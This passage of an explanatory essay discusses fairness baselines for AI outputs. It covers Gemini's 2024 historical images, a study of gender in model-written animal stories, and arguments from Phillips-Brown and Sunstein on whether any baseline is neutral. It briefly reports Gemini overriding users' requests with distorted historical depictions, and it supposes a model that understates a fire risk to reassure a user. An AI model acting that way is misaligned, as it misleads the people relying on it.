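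**Historical images** brought the problem to public attention in February 2024, when users found that Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being told to. Google suspended the service. (The 2025 version of van der Linden and colleagues' paper dates this to February 2025, but Huang and colleagues cite newspaper coverage from February 2024.) The racial makeup of German soldiers in the Second World War is fairly clear, and it was far from an equal split. Showing racial groups in equal shares also gives a false picture of who served a regime that persecuted people for their race.

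Wang and colleagues attribute the images to a failure to distinguish fair differences from harmful prejudice. The mistake was to apply the same target to every request. A varied set of pictures would be much easier to defend if the prompt had asked for a doctor in a modern city. It would also be fine for the soldiers if the user were casting a play and wanted actors of every background.

Talking animals are the hardest case because there is no real population of them to provide a base rate. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal says that it must go to a river, farm, store or kitchen. They used seven kinds of animal, collected 23,800 stories and inferred gender from the pronouns. The animal was female in 2.2 percent of the stories and male in 40.6 percent. The other 57.2 percent used "it" or repeated the animal's name, except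 for a couple of stories that used "they".

The sex ratio of real bears doesn't help much, since fictional bears aren't a sample of the real population. If popular children's books were the reference instead, a model would count as accurate for copying their skew toward male characters. According to the University of Washington (2026), most of the common kinds of animal in 300 such books were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90 percent of the time.

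Finkley and colleagues' third reference was a survey by the online publication The Pudding (2025), in which about 1,300 people continued nearly the same story. The survey used only the river version of the story, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories.

| | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 75% |
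| Models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 92% |
| Models, all settings | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 95% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to make an animal female. In the river setting alone, they were just under five times less likely. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in that setting, because they avoided gender more often. The respondents were readers of The Pudding who saw the survey by email or on social media, so they may not represent the public. Their answers also only describe how people write, and writing three male animals for every female one isn't necessarily a good standard for models to match.

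*Neutrality Bites* argues that avoiding gender looks fair but erases female characters. The data show that female characters are scarce more clearly than they show that neutral wording is the cause. If the models had given every animal a gender, in the same proportions as the animals they did gender, only about 5 percent would have been female, so most of the shortage comes from the choice between "he" and "she". Neutral wording may add to it, since birds and cats, which people made female relatively often, were also the animals that models most often left without a gender. Finkley and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that developers trained the models to avoid gender, and English speakers often call an animal "it" anyway.

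They recommend a more equal distribution that still leaves room for ambiguous characters. That is a reasonable ideal for children's stories, but it doesn't specify what share of the animals should be female. If "it" counts as a third category, equal shares would make a third of the animals female. If only gendered animals count, half of those should be female, and any number of others could be neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Allen Institute for AI's small OLMo 3 would then fall short in very different ways. GPT-5.1 made 65 percent of its animals male and 2 percent female, while OLMo 3 left 85 percent without a gender and split the rest less unevenly, with 12 percent male and 3 percent female.

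### Whether any baseline is neutral

Neither official statistics nor equal shares offer a clearly neutral baseline for settling these disputes. Official statistics can seem neutral because nobody running the study chose the shares, and equal shares can seem neutral because they favor nobody.

Phillips-Brown, a philosopher, considers an algorithm neutral only if no values outside its aim affect its results. A search engine's aim is to show relevant pages, so it isn't neutral if it moves its owner's products up the list. But relevance has several parts. One page about hurricanes may be more detailed, while another covers a more famous storm. If a child is just curious about hurricanes, relevance doesn't determine which page should come first, so some other value has to. Choosing at random runs into the same difficulty the newspaper had with candidates and parties. Phillips-Brown concludes that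 a completely neutral search engine is impossible.

He says outside values can affect a result by overriding the aim or by supplementing it. Overriding, as when a search engine ranks a less relevant page above a more relevant one, is avoidable. But when the aim leaves the order open, something else has to settle it, so supplementing is unavoidable.

The distinction fits language models well. A model that understated a fire risk to reassure the user would override the aim of the question, and the Gemini images overrode what many users had asked for. But a request for a story about a bear doesn't specify the bear's gender, so the model has to use "he", "she", "it" or something else. Calling that choice biased because the developer's values influenced it would be unhelpful, since some values or accidents of training always influence such choices.

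A baseline taken from the present state of the world is also not necessarily neutral, a problem the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about American law. He objects that treating the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as neutral makes changes to it look partisan, even though that distribution is itself partly a product of law. According to Harvard Law School's summary of *The Partial Constitution*, he urges that public deliberation be free of "a principle of neutrality based on the status quo".

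Sunstein connected the argument to *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. He argued that the judges of that era treated the common law as part of nature and saw laws that redistributed wealth as a departure from it. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* examines whether that history is right, but the general point about baselines doesn't depend on the answer.

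The share of women among engineers is partly the result of past decisions about schooling, hiring and law. By Sunstein's argument, a developer whose model matches that share has made a choice, just like one who aims for half, and can't justify it by calling it neutral. However, Sunstein is writing about what governments should do, and reporting a share is different from preserving it. Someone who wants more women to become engineers needs to know that the share is 15 percent. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to matching reality by default in stories, where the figure guides whom the model shows, than to giving the real figure to someone who asks.

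Some baselines are still better than others. A base rate can be the right standard for a risk estimate because the person needs it to make a decision, even if it isn't neutral about everything else. Phillips-Brown's notion of local neutrality is similar in that it excludes only values of a certain kind. A search engine can't exclude all outside values, but it can exclude its owner's financial interests. Likewise, a model's crime estimate can be free of its developer's political hopes, even though someone had to choose the country, the year and the definition of crime.

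Local neutrality may not satisfy everyone. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine that heavily weights how well known a topic is, with no political motive. A small, little-known party would rank low and have grounds for complaint, because a different weighting would have been just as relevant. Groups that writers rarely mention could make the same complaint about a model that fills its stories with whoever appears most often in its training text. The developer may not have intended to leave them out, but nothing in the request for a story required it.

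The purpose of an output can also be unclear or disputed. A parent may want a bedtime story to be charming, a publisher may want it to sell, and a researcher may care mostly about what a million such stories teach children. Parents can ask for more female bears in a story, but those who don't think to ask will get whatever mix the developer's training happened to produce.
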